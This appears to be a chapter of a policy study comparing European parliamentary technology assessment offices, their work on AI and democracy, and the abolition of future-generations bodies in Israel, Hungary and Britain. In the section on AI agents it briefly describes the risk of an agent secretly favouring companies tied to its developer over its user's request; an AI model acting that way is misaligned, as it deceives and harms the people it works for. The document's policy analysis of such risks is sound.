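When the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, several European parliaments already had technology assessment offices. German politicians had often treated OTA as the model, according to the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). According to *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, the European offices nevertheless differed from it in organisation, methods and mission, and technology assessment in general moved towards involving the public. The offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which had 14 full members and 11 associates in 2024.

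### Three ways to organise the work

EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish between permanent committees of MPs, separate units within a parliament's administration, and independent institutes with a standing mandate to advise parliament. Finland's Committee for the Future is an example of the first. Which form a parliament chooses affects who can start a study and how blunt its conclusions can be.

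In France, members of parliament carry out technology assessments themselves. The Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) has 18 deputies and 18 senators, and the two chambers fund it. Requests come from the leadership of either chamber, from committees, or from groups of members. OPECST then appoints some of its members as rapporteurs, who hold hearings and write the report with help from parliamentary staff. They can make any recommendations their colleagues agree to publish. They also present the results themselves. TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France* records that three OPECST members spoke to the heads of EPTA's offices about nuclear energy, research integrity and plastic pollution. A rapporteur who has spent months on a subject can later vote on it and argue about it with party colleagues. But rapporteurs must also attend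 to their constituencies and other committees, and few are experts in AI.

TAB is a unit of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which has run it under contract to Germany's parliament since 1990, so it sits outside the parliamentary administration. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology does similar work from inside parliament. The Bundestag (2025) gives three reasons in its data handbook for using an outside institute: closer links with existing expertise, administrative flexibility, and less risk of party influence. India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years* put TAB's budget at about €2.6 million a year and its research team at ten people, a small fraction of OTA's size.

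MPs keep tight control of what TAB studies. For the 2026/27 programme, the process ran as follows, according to TAB:

1. In spring 2026, the chair of the research committee, Karl Lauterbach, invited suggestions. Parliamentary groups and specialist committees sent in about 50.
2. A group of rapporteurs, with one MP from each parliamentary group, made a first selection.
3. TAB turned the chosen subjects into project plans.
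4. On 24 June the research committee approved three full assessments and nine shorter studies, to be finished by the end of 2027. TAB will also write short briefs on six other subjects from the list.

The rapporteurs choose subjects and accept finished reports by consensus, so any party in the Bundestag can hold up a study it dislikes. Consensus also makes it harder for any party to dismiss a TAB report as the work of its opponents, as some Republicans dismissed OTA's papers on missile defence. TAB sets out options for action and leaves the choice to politicians. Once the committee has accepted a report, the report becomes a printed paper of the Bundestag and enters parliamentary debate (TAB's *Assessing the impact of technology* (2025)).

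This dependence on MPs can also interrupt TAB's work. After the early election of 2025, the research committee had to form again and choose new rapporteurs, and the monthly meetings between rapporteurs and TAB resumed only in September.

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut has much more freedom. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science pays for it, but its own board decides what it studies. The institute's *Work Programme 2025-2026* (Rathenau Instituut, 2025) keeps the broad themes of the previous two years and sets out new projects within them. The institute also takes commissions. *Signals for the Future* (Wals, Karstens and colleagues, 2025) answers a question from the Dutch intelligence service about how to protect the country as technology changes the way people deal with each other. One possibility it considers is that in ten years people will communicate mainly through platforms run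 by powerful technology companies.

The Rathenau Instituut advises government and the public as well as parliament, and may recommend a particular policy. It also repeats some of its studies. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), describes a new edition of a study of public trust in science. Trust in science had risen, while trust in politics and the courts had fallen. But the group of people with little trust in science had also grown, and the institute planned to find out why in 2026. A slow loss of human influence would also need to be measured repeatedly, with research into whatever had changed.

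| | OPECST (France) | TAB (Germany) | Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the studies? | MPs and senators | Scientists under contract | The institute's own researchers |
| Who sets the agenda? | The two chambers and their members | The research committee, by agreement between the parties | The institute's board |
| Who pays? | The two chambers | The Bundestag | A government ministry |
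| May it recommend? | Yes | It offers options | Yes |

Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices*, which compared 15 such institutions, also looked at other differences that matter: their legal status, their mission and how widely they define a subject.

### Denmark's citizen conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the 1980s, went furthest in involving the public. It adapted its best-known method, the consensus conference, from meetings at which American doctors agreed on how to use new treatments, and replaced the doctors with ordinary citizens.

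The board invited a sample of the population to apply and chose about 15 people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds, none of them specialists in the subject. They spent two weekends learning about it, then wrote the questions they wanted answered and helped choose the experts to answer them. The experts answered at a public conference lasting three or four days, where the citizens questioned them further. The citizens then withdrew to write a statement they could all accept. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions, and the board sent the result to parliament.

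The first consensus conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. The citizens opposed the genetic modification of animals, and parliament left animal projects out of a national biotechnology research programme. Supporters of the method usually cite this example, although some MPs were already uneasy about such research. Interest spread to other countries, and in December 1995 TAB devoted an issue of its newsletter to whether consensus conferences were a new element of democratic technology policy.

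On human agency, the method has an advantage over expert reports. Whether handing work to AI helps people or displaces them depends partly on what they want to keep doing themselves, and researchers can't decide that for them. The conference also gave its members practice in contesting experts. But it involved about 15 people at a time, and parliament remained free to ignore them.

### What 19 offices said about AI and democracy

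EPTA's members choose a common subject each year, under a presidency that rotates between countries. Norway held it in 2024, and the Norwegian Board of Technology asked members three questions about AI:

- How are people using it in political campaigns and public debate?
- How are parliaments and the public sector using it?
- How can democracies control and govern it?

EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) summarises answers from nineteen members, including offices in the United States and Japan. Norway's office wrote the summary and presented the answers in Oslo to representatives of 27 parliaments.

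The answers on campaigning were mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings and videos. The Danish People's Party, for example, published a fake video of the prime minister abolishing Christmas and Easter. EPTA's members had seen no lasting or systematic effect on elections, but thought it too early to dismiss the danger, partly because much of this material circulates in closed groups where researchers can't count it. They also warned that exaggerated talk of disinformation could damage trust. They mainly advised combining measures such as labelling, education and codes of conduct for parties. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in the super election year of 2024* later concluded that AI had not decided the elections and that AI-made disinformation had mainly confirmed what people already believed.

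Deepfakes are a poor guide to gradual disempowerment, because people make them to deceive and the victims have good reason to complain. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe come from uses of AI that nearly everyone involved finds helpful. The offices found several such uses in parliaments and public services.

In France, a language model summarises amendments to bills, comments on them and sends each to the appropriate committee and ministry. The job used to take one person six to ten hours and now takes 15 minutes. In Britain, a government unit was testing generative AI for analysing responses to public consultations. Neither system makes law, but a summary can determine which amendments an MP reads, and a minister who sees only the software's account of a consultation will not know what it left out. Officials may have handed over more than they intended, by the definition of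 delegation used here.

EPTA reported that governments had mostly ruled out automated decisions so far. Its members wrote that "caution is advised when using AI to automate decisions that impact peoples' lives". They also reported some stricter rules. Luxembourg's parliament had adopted a charter that forbade using AI mainly to replace human workers. The Dutch government required an assessment of privacy effects and of the algorithm itself before any public body used generative AI.

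The Austrian contribution listed AI tools that people in the Austrian parliament might be using, but its researchers had "no empirical evidence" on what MPs and their staff actually used. Their institute regularly advises that parliament. If it did not know how far MPs relied on AI, it was unlikely to know this about companies or courts.

On democratic control, EPTA mostly collected what governments were already doing, and it is hard to find a single proposal that all 19 members endorsed. The examples fall into a few groups:

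- Political responsibility: France had appointed a minister for AI, Poland's parliament had set up a subcommittee, and the Committee for the Future in Lithuania's parliament had a working group on gaps in the law.
- Supervision: Spain had created an agency to enforce the EU's AI Act, and Catalonia a commission of ministries and public agencies to supervise AI in public services and evaluate its effects.
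- Testing: Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes that study the safety of AI models, and Luxembourg had an observatory that checks language models for bias.
- Independence from foreign companies: many countries were paying for supercomputers and for language models trained in their own languages.

EPTA's members defined democratic control partly as "governments' ability to control how technologies are designed, developed and disseminated". They worried that a few mostly American companies had the data, skills and computing power to build AI, so Europe might lose its say over a technology its public services would depend on. They recommended that AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, largely run on models developed and operated domestically.

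This would give a state more power over its suppliers, but it would not necessarily give citizens more power over the state. If a welfare ministry moved its decisions from an American model to a national one, claimants would find the decisions just as hard to contest. A government with its own AI might also need its citizens less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. National control would still address part of the problem, because a country that cannot switch off or replace a foreign system has lost some ability to reverse its decisions.

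Several of the new bodies also had the difficulty of combining promotion with oversight. Spain's agency was to promote innovation and enforce the law, and Catalonia's commission was to promote AI in public services and supervise it. The Welsh Government's Office for AI has the same difficulty.

EPTA then turned to other topics. Its joint report for 2025 was about energy, with contributions from 20 members (EPTA (2025)), and its conference in Athens in November 2026 was about sustainable urban mobility (EPTA (2026)). Rotating topics is fair to members with other priorities, but nobody has put the three questions to the 19 offices again. If EPTA asked even the question about parliaments and public services every two years, it would get comparable answers from many countries with little effort. It could then tell, for instance, whether governments were still ruling out automated decisions.

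### Austria's study for its parliament

The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), part of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, examined the subject in more depth. The Austrian parliament commissioned a study of generative AI and democracy in spring 2024, and Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues reported the results to parliament in *Generative AI and democracy* (2025).

Much of the study concerns elections and false information. ITA's two-page summary, *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025), explains that fakes are now cheap, persuasive and easy to make without special knowledge. It adds that technical means are unlikely to identify AI-made content reliably, even in the long term. That weakens the case for labelling, since a dishonest author will leave the label off and nobody can prove that it should be there.

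Two of their other findings are closer to gradual disempowerment. They expected public debate to become less diverse in the medium term, even if nobody intends to deceive. Sahoo's index of cultural influence includes a score for this. They also described how economic power is becoming more concentrated among the companies that develop AI, and connected this with Austria's ability to run its democratic institutions on systems it controls.

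The researchers highlighted ten measures for parliament to examine. Most would protect political debate, for example through a code of conduct for politicians, better teaching about media and AI, and a European online platform for discussion. Three would help people keep a say over the change itself. Parliament could set up a commission of enquiry on democracy and AI. It could "hold nationwide citizens' forums on fundamental issues of democratic discourse", which would apply the Danish method across a whole country. It could also support more research and an "annual monitoring report on digital political communication in Austria".

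The annual report would be the most useful of these for spotting slow change, but it would cover only political communication. Still, once an office had a budget and a method for one yearly report, parliament could widen the report's subject more easily than create a new office.

### Agents and automated decisions

Since 2024, European offices have paid more attention to AI that acts for people. *Large Action Models* (Hille, 2024), a short brief for TAB, described systems that operate software on a user's behalf and so "mediate between human intention and digital execution", which comes close to a definition of delegation. The brief raised questions about privacy, trust and regulation. It was part of TAB's horizon scanning, which looks for developments that may later need a full study.

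ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), a six-page brief for the Austrian parliament, followed in May. It explained that agents combine a language model with some ability to plan and with tools, such as a web browser or access to a calendar. A user can therefore give an agent a fairly vague goal and let it work out the steps. Companies were also developing standards so that agents from different firms could work together.

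The researchers saw four problems:

- Agents inherit the unreliability of language models, and a wrong action does more immediate harm than a wrong answer.
- They need access to sensitive information, such as emails and payment details.
- Their incentives are unclear. A user who asks for the cheapest flight can't be sure that the agent isn't favouring a company with ties to its developer.
- The law does not settle who pays if an agent buys something its user never wanted, or which contracts an agent can validly make.

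The point about incentives is the most relevant to human agency, because someone else's interests could gradually shape millions of purchases without any user noticing. But the researchers treated it as a risk to the individual customer, and did not consider what might happen if most firms and public offices worked through agents, or whether those organisations could go back to doing the work themselves. One expert submission to Finland's committee, on long chains of AI suppliers, went further.

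They did recognise that a single brief would not be enough, and proposed continuous monitoring of agents, or of AI generally, beginning with a short study to decide what to monitor. Their own text supports this proposal, because they wrote in 2025 that logic was not a strength of generative AI, and advances in AI systems have since made that judgement out of date.

Germany's TAB now plans to study the potential and risks of AI agents, AI in health care, and AI's effects on the cultural and media sectors as part of its 2026/27 programme. The programme also includes "Law as Code", which means writing laws so that computers can process and apply them. Laws written mainly for machines might be harder for people to follow, which is one of the signs Kulveit and colleagues want someone to watch for. But legal rules that a computer can test for contradictions might also be easier for people to check.

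Together, these projects touch on the economy, culture and government. But TAB will carry them out as separate studies, each with its own outside experts, and some will not finish until late 2027, three years after Hille's brief. TAB was also late to shift its emphasis to AI. It completed eight full assessments in 2024 and 2025, and none was mainly about AI (TAB, 2026).

Of the six shorter studies TAB finished in those years, one dealt with deepfakes and another with HR analytics, the analysis of data about employees, in public administration. TAB found that HR analytics could help managers plan recruitment and training but could also lead to discrimination. It called for transparent criteria, strict ethical limits on the use of data, and the early involvement of staff councils, the bodies that represent public employees. OTA had asked for much the same safeguards for electronic monitoring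 in 1987. Unlike most of the American office workers OTA studied, German public employees can insist on such safeguards through their staff councils.

The Austrian and Dutch offices have newer work that may come closer still. ITA's *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026), a monitoring report for parliament, has a chapter on whether AI will leave workers less skilled and beginners without a way into a job, and an updated chapter on AI companions for lonely people. Both topics correspond to losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe in the economy and culture. EPTA's list of new projects includes two from the Netherlands, one on digital autonomy and one called "Does convenience serve people?", which is also a good question to ask about gradual disempowerment.

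Politicians have sometimes been bolder than these offices. In June 2026 Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, presented the report *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* on behalf of its political committee. Bergamini (2026) warned that people may entrust AI with more decisions, misjudge what it can do, and lower their own standards of thinking. The draft resolution calls for AI systems that "empower humans without replacing them". It also recommends that states consider "a moratorium on the development of super AI" and that national parliaments set up permanent committees on AI.

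Bergamini could write this because a political committee doesn't have to keep to options that every party accepts. The draft is also much less precise than the Austrian work. In it, Bergamini calls for democratic oversight of AI from development to use, but doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out how many decisions people have already handed over to it.

### How much influence have these offices had?

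The Bundestag's handbook lists which committees considered TAB's reports between 1991 and March 2022, and which took the lead. The figures add up to 90 cases in which a committee led on a report. The research committee, which commissions TAB's work, led in 39 of them, so other committees led in most cases. Between 2017 and 2022, the legal affairs committee discussed ten TAB reports and the committee on digital policy eight, though neither led on any.

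These figures address one of the complaints about Finland's committee, whose reports rarely attract much attention elsewhere in parliament, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind. A committee can put a report on its agenda without acting on it. TAB's latest activity report also mentions growing numbers of website visits and social media followers, which are easier to count but are even weaker evidence of an effect on the law.

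In 2002 and 2003, several offices worked together in a project called TAMI (Technology Assessment in Europe: Between Method and Impact) to agree on what "impact" means. They distinguished between adding to what people know, changing their opinions, and causing someone to act. They applied each of these to technical, social and political questions, which gave nine kinds of effect. An office can have an impact by this standard even if no law changes, for instance by getting two hostile groups to accept the same facts. The standard is fairer to the offices, but it makes failure harder to recognise, since almost any report adds to what somebody knows.

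A later EU project, PACITA (Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment), supported *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich 2014), which modelled each technology assessment institution's links with parliament, government, science and society. Such a model can help a country design an office, but an office can have good connections without achieving results.

Much of the other evidence comes from the offices themselves. In EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, members describe their own achievements. OPECST, for example, calls itself a "special interlocutor" for scientists. The offices know their work best, but they also have budgets to defend.

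In Austria, ITA briefed the parliament on deepfakes in 2018, when few politicians had heard of them. Parliament then asked the government for a plan, and a working party of several ministries, led by the interior ministry, produced an "Action Plan Deepfakes" in 2022. This account comes from ITA's own chapter of the EPTA report, but the briefing probably had some influence, since it came early and the parliament that received it went on to request the plan. It is less clear how much difference the briefing made, because deepfakes became far more common in those four years and the government might well have written a plan anyway.

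The study of generative AI followed a similar route, but less successfully. ITA gave parliament a short assessment in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, and advised it to take up the issue. Parliament ordered the full study about a year later, and a group of MPs discussed an interim report in July 2024. The researchers had warned parliament in good time about a risk to elections, but they finished the study in January 2025, after Austria's general election the previous September.

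Influence is hard to prove even when a decision follows a report that recommended it. Politicians hear the same advice from ministries, companies, campaigners and newspapers, and seldom record which source persuaded them. The EU was writing its own rules on labelling AI content while national offices were recommending labels, so a new labelling rule in one country is weak evidence that its office influenced the decision. TAB also offers parliament several options. It can point to its report if parliament adopts one of them, but a report that covers most of the plausible choices will match almost any decision. The clearest test would be to compare similar decisions made with and without a study, but parliaments do not choose subjects for study at random, so the decisions may differ in other ways too.

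### The Danish and Flemish closures

Denmark's Board of Technology was known internationally for its consensus conferences, but it depended on an annual state grant. In 2011 a new government removed the grant from its 2012 budget to save money. The board's staff carried on as a private non-profit foundation, which has to earn its income from projects, many of them funded by the EU. The foundation kept its expertise and still contributed the Danish chapter to EPTA's 2024 report. But an organisation that depends on commissions can study a slow change only while somebody pays for it, and the Danish parliament lost an adviser whose work it did not have to commission. Denmark is now only an associate member of EPTA.

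The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its technology assessment office, the Institute Society and Technology, at the end of 2012. Flanders is no longer listed among EPTA's members, although Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, is an associate.

The Danish board lost its funding from the government, while the Flemish institute lost the support of the parliament that it served and that funded it. Moving an office's budget from ministers to parliament, as the Senedd committee wants for the Welsh Commissioner, would therefore protect it from only the first of these dangers. Involving the public did not save the Danish board either. The citizens who took part in its conferences had learned a great deal about technology and democracy, but there were too few of them to make closing it unpopular.

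## Why are institutions for the long term so often weak or abolished?

Nine of the 25 future-generations bodies on Rose's list no longer exist, so Denmark and Flanders are not unusual. Israel's parliament abolished its commissioner's post after one term, Hungary's parliament turned an independent ombudsman into a deputy, and in Britain a minister stopped funding the country's body.

### Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations

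In 2000 Tommy Lapid, a member of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, introduced a bill to create a commissioner for future generations as an independent public corporation. Ministers would have had to consult it before issuing regulations under any law it decided mattered to later generations. Shoham and Lamay (2006), in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, recall that the coalition government would accept no more than an advisory unit inside the Knesset, funded from the Knesset's budget. This is an insider's account, since Shlomo Shoham was the commissioner.

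The law passed in March 2001. It covered 12 fields, including technology, education and the economy, but left out defence and foreign affairs. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations explained the procedure in a guide to its work:

1. The Knesset's staff sent the commissioner every bill, and its committees sent him draft regulations.
2. He told the Speaker which bills mattered to future generations.
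3. The chairs of the committees handling those bills had to invite him to their debates and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. A summary of his opinion went to the full chamber with the bill.

The commissioner could also demand information from any body that Israel's state auditor could inspect, such as a ministry, a local council or a state company. A minister could refuse such a demand only to protect national security, foreign relations or public safety, or if another law forbade disclosure. Shoham used this power to get data on water pollution and the records of a committee that approved genetic experiments on people. He also demanded the medical files of workers at a state chemical plant that had closed in 2004, most of whom turned out to be ill. The government was not dealing with the matter, so he took it to the press.

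Shoham's right to reasonable time was more powerful than it looked. If the Knesset does not pass a budget by March, it must dissolve and hold an election, so even a short delay can endanger a government. Just before the vote on the 2003 budget, ministers wanted to postpone a law to bring children with special needs into ordinary schools by several years. This would have saved less than 1% of the budget, and Shoham argued that it would cost society far more once the children grew up. He let officials know that he would ask for more time if he had to, and the government gave way.

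He seldom used this threat, and never formally, because neither the coalition nor the opposition wanted an election and he risked angering both. Krajnyák (2023) nevertheless calls it an "informal veto power" in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*.

The office faced opposition from the start. It opened during a dispute over welfare cuts, and the press called it a luxury. One early bill would have reduced its powers and another would have abolished it. Shoham responded by seeking publicity, and found that Knesset members took the office more seriously once the media did. But when his term ended in 2006 nobody replaced him, and by then Lapid had left parliament. Krajnyák dates the formal abolition to 2007, while other accounts put it in 2010.

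The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes a parliamentary researcher who said Knesset members gave two reasons for ending the commission. It cost too much, and it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member objected that it was not just supplying facts but "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The commission could afford no more than four professional staff, so interference was probably the more important complaint.

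### Hungary's ombudsman

In Hungary the idea of an ombudsman for future generations came from outside parliament. In 2000 Védegylet, a campaign group whose name means roughly "Protect the Future", published a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of the country's Constitutional Court. The political parties showed little interest, so Védegylet and its allies set up a "shadow" ombudsman, which took up environmental cases and reported on them annually. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) credits this campaign and Sólyom's support for the office's eventual creation. By 2007 Sólyom was President of Hungary, and parliament approved the office almost unanimously. In May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for six years.

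Fülöp told his interviewer, Lotherington, that the office dealt with about 200 substantial complaints a year from citizens and campaign groups. It also advised parliament on legislation and studied new issues, such as alternative ways to measure social development. He recalled that the government had accepted many of the office's legislative proposals, wholly or in part. The Converge research project, however, judged that the office had only a limited influence on legislation to protect future generations.

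Viktor Orbán's alliance won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without help from other parties. From January 2012 the new constitution merged the separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp became one of two deputies, with a staff of four. He said there had been an attempt to abolish the office, and that hundreds of campaign groups, religious organisations and some politicians had saved the deputy's post. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* (2012) reported that he left in September 2012. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, from the ombudsman's own website, says he resigned because of the changes.

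Because the merger applied to the whole ombudsman system, the government did not have to say what was wrong with this office. Debisso and Szabó present it as a general reform and think it brought advantages. Szabó later held the deputy's post, which may have influenced this view. Their main example is from 2013, when the town of Ózd closed public water taps because some poor families owed it money. The Commissioner and the deputy argued in a joint report that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, even if they cannot pay, and that protecting water supplies serves present and future generations.

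The report on Ózd carried the authority of a human rights commissioner, which the deputy alone could not have given it. But it concerned living people with dry taps, who could complain for themselves. The deputy can also go to the Constitutional Court only through the Commissioner. Yet on paper the reform widened the job, giving four people a much larger subject. The first law was essentially about the right to a healthy environment, whereas the new constitution refers to the interests of future generations in general, which could include schools or the national debt.

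### Britain's Sustainable Development Commission

Britain's Labour government created the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 to advise ministers on balancing economic, social and environmental needs over the long term. It later also became a watchdog, reporting every year on the sustainability of the government's own operations (National Audit Office's *Sustainable Development* (2010)). The UK government owned the commission jointly with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and ministers could ignore whatever it told them.

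In 2006, when the British government was considering new nuclear power stations, the Sustainable Development Commission gathered eight background papers and published its advice in *The role of nuclear power in a low carbon economy* (2006). It accepted that nuclear power produced little carbon, but calculated that doubling capacity would cut emissions by only 8% of their 1990 level by 2035. Later generations would have to look after the waste for thousands of years, and might bear the burdens without getting the benefits. The commission also feared that a new programme would commit Britain to an inflexible, centralised electricity system for 50 years, which comes close to a concern about human agency. It saw "no justification" for a new programme at that time, but the government went ahead with its plans.

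Labour lost power in May 2010. On 22 July the new environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that her department, Defra, would stop funding the commission at the end of the financial year. In her statement (Defra, 2010), she praised its work, mentioned the need to reduce public spending, and said she would lead on sustainability herself: "I am not willing simply to delegate this responsibility to an external body."

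Cost alone is a poor explanation for the UK government's decision to abolish the Sustainable Development Commission. BBC News' *UK government axes its sustainability watchdog* put Defra's contribution at £1.9 million a year, out of a departmental budget of about £3 billion. On the day of the announcement, the commission reported that green measures had saved the government £60–70 million. Jonathon Porritt, who had chaired it for nine years, said ministers did not want anyone independent to audit them. Hilary Benn, Labour's environment spokesman, made a similar claim. Both had reasons to criticise the decision, but the statement by Caroline Spelman, the environment secretary, shows that she did not want an outside body to do the job.

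The Ecologist's *Jonathon Porritt slams Government decision to scrap crucial watchdog* describes another possible grievance. In 2009 the commission published a report questioning economic growth, and the Treasury reportedly replied that this was not the kind of advice the government needed. But Labour was in power then and did not close the commission.

Spelman could withdraw the commission's funding without a vote in parliament. Joan Walley, who chaired the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, complained that MPs had no chance to debate the decision. Her committee later warned that losing the commission's experience put the government's environmental plans at risk, and that Defra had too little influence over other departments to replace the commission (UK Parliament's *Embedding sustainable development across Government* (2011)).

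Jane Davidson, the Welsh environment minister, objected to the closure and promised new arrangements. She later proposed the law that created today's Future Generations Commissioner, who has firmer legal powers than the closed body had.

### Which explanations fit?

People who do not yet exist cannot vote, donate or protest, so they cannot reward anyone who defends them. The United Nations made this point in a 2013 report on future generations, and the New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston calls the resulting tilt towards the present a "presentist bias". This bias helps explain why such bodies are few and have small budgets. It cannot be the whole explanation for their weakness or abolition, because future people cannot vote in Finland either, and the Committee for the Future there has lasted more than thirty years.

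Support from living people varied much more. Hungarian campaigners and churches could not keep Fülöp's office independent, but they apparently stopped the government from abolishing it. Such a body has to outlast the patrons who help start it. All three had lost important patrons by the time they got into trouble: Lapid had left the Knesset, Sólyom's presidency had ended in 2010, and Labour was in opposition.

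A second explanation is that governments have no duty to act on advice. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes two remedies for short-term thinking. Insulating devices move authority from elected politicians to independent bodies, while constraining devices bind politicians to rules by attaching consequences to breaking them. The British commission was neither kind of device. It was independent enough to criticise ministers, but it had no authority over nuclear policy and could impose no consequences for rejecting its advice. This explains the commission's weakness better than its closure, because a government that can ignore an adviser has little need to get rid of one. The government probably closed it because published criticism is embarrassing even when it has no legal force. According to BBC News, the commission's annual report sometimes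 made uncomfortable reading for ministers.

Control of funding mattered most in Britain. Defra provided about two-thirds of the Sustainable Development Commission's funding and was part of the government that the commission monitored, according to Building's *Environment secretary's decision likely to spell the end of the Sustainable Development*. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments could not easily keep a UK-wide body going with the remaining third. The Welsh Commissioner faces the same risk because its budget also comes from ministers.

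Taking the budget away from ministers does not fully protect such a body, as the Flemish closure showed. The Knesset also abolished a commissioner it paid for, whose greatest influence was over the Knesset's own timetable. In Hungary the threat came through the constitution rather than the budget. In all three cases, people whom the body could criticise or inconvenience also had the power to close or demote it.

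Political scientists often add that the benefits of long-term policy are spread thinly over many people, while its costs fall on a few who will fight back. This theory fits disputes inside government better than it fits the campaigns against such bodies. One would expect industries to lead those campaigns, but the known opponents in Israel and Britain were mostly politicians. Companies may have lobbied in private, though there is little sign of it in these accounts. Inside government, the finance ministry stood to lose its saving at once in the dispute over special needs, while the benefits would arrive over decades and help other ministries' budgets. Similarly, Defra paid most of the British commission's bill, but the savings from green measures were spread across government.

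### Do weaker bodies last longer?

The remaining explanation is that strong powers provoke abolition. If so, the designers of any overseer would have to choose between making it influential and making it last. A fair test of this explanation must include institutions that survived as well as the well-known ones that were abolished. Krajnyák describes several survivors, including New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who investigates and advises parliament, and Canada's Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, who works inside the national audit office and checks whether federal departments meet their goals.

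| Body | Main powers | Funder | Years | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | Demand information; take time to comment on bills | Knesset | 2001–2006 | Knesset abolished it |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | Investigate complaints; propose laws | State budget | 2008–2011 | Parliament made it a deputy's post |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Advise; report yearly on government | Four UK governments | 2000–2011 | Main funder withdrew |
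| US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Study technologies; obtain information | Congress | 1974–1995 | Congress ended its funding |
| Danish Board of Technology | Advise; run citizen conferences | State grant | 1980s–2011 | Became a private foundation |
| New Zealand's Commissioner for the Environment | Investigate; advise parliament | Parliament | Since 1986 | Survives |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Reply to government reports | Parliament | Since 1993 | Survives |
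| Canada's Commissioner of the Environment | Audit federal departments | National audit office | Since 1995 | Survives |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Review public bodies; recommend changes | Welsh Government | Since 2016 | Survives |

Only Israel's commissioner could delay a government's decisions, and he served only one term. Members of the Knesset said they resented the interference, so this power very probably contributed to the abolition of his office. But this is a single case, and a different commissioner might have used the same power without alarming anyone.

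Several cases count against the other half of the supposed trade-off, that weak bodies survive. OTA could not obstruct anything and carefully avoided recommending policies, yet Congress closed it. The British commission and the Danish board had no power to obstruct either. A body that gives up powers to protect itself may therefore still be abolished.

Politicians have one less reason to close a harmless body, but its harmlessness does not give them a reason to keep it. The survivors in the table mostly have some other protection. Finland's committee consists of MPs, who enjoy the work and gain prestige from it. Canada's commissioner belongs to an audit office that parliament needs anyway. Hungary's deputy has survived inside a larger human rights office, although in a much smaller role. The drawback of belonging to a larger organisation is that its head decides how much staff and attention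 the subject gets.

Nine cases are too few to settle the question, and these nine are not a random sample. Writers on future generations tend to study the same few bodies, partly because the 2013 UN report picked out eight national institutions as models. Researchers are much less likely to study a small office that closed quietly, or one that has survived for decades without achieving anything.

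The sample also leaves out bodies that parliaments refused to create. The commissioner Lapid first proposed would have had considerably stronger powers than Shoham, but the coalition would not accept it. Hungarian campaigners failed twice before 2007. If politicians block the strongest designs at the start, the trade-off may be real but hardly show up in a comparison of existing bodies.

Several of the closures may also share a cause, so they should not count as independent tests. The British, Hungarian, Danish and Flemish changes all happened between 2010 and 2012, when many European governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis. New governments had also recently taken office in Britain, Hungary and Denmark, and new governments often reorganise what they inherit.

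It is also unclear whether bodies for the long term close more often than other advisory bodies. In the statement that ended the Sustainable Development Commission's funding, Spelman also announced plans to abolish the Inland Waterways Advisory Council, the Agricultural Wages Board and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had existed for 40 years. Nine of Rose's 25 bodies were lost, but whether that is unusually many cannot be judged without the closure rate for similar public bodies.

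### The case against unelected guardians

The Knesset member who complained about moral judgements had a serious point. Voters cannot remove a commissioner who balances present and future badly, as they can a minister, and future generations cannot object if the commissioner misrepresents them. Supporters of such offices take this worry seriously. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2023), from the Jesuit social policy centre JESC, has a chapter heading on whether these offices amount to "representation or dictatorship in the name of the future".

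In *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, Beckman and Uggla (2017) argue that an ombudsman is weak because it cannot punish or compel anyone. They argue that this also makes the office easier for governments to accept and more compatible with democracy, and that it can still have an effect. Their chapter appears in *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016), a collection of proposals that range from youth quotas to a randomly chosen chamber of parliament.

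Israel does not fit this answer neatly. Shoham could not compel anyone either, but a budget deadline made his right to prepare an opinion almost a veto. The government gave way at least partly because it could not risk a delay, whatever it thought of his argument. Whether a power is merely advisory depends on the timetable as well as the law.

Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, would therefore let these offices propose laws but not delay or prevent them, so elected members would keep the final say. But a proposal then needs a majority from the same politicians whose short-term thinking is the problem. Shoham's office drafted a bill to make sustainable development a constitutional right, and two members of the Knesset introduced it. The coalition insisted on an ordinary law, and the two sides were still negotiating when Shoham and Lamay wrote their chapter.

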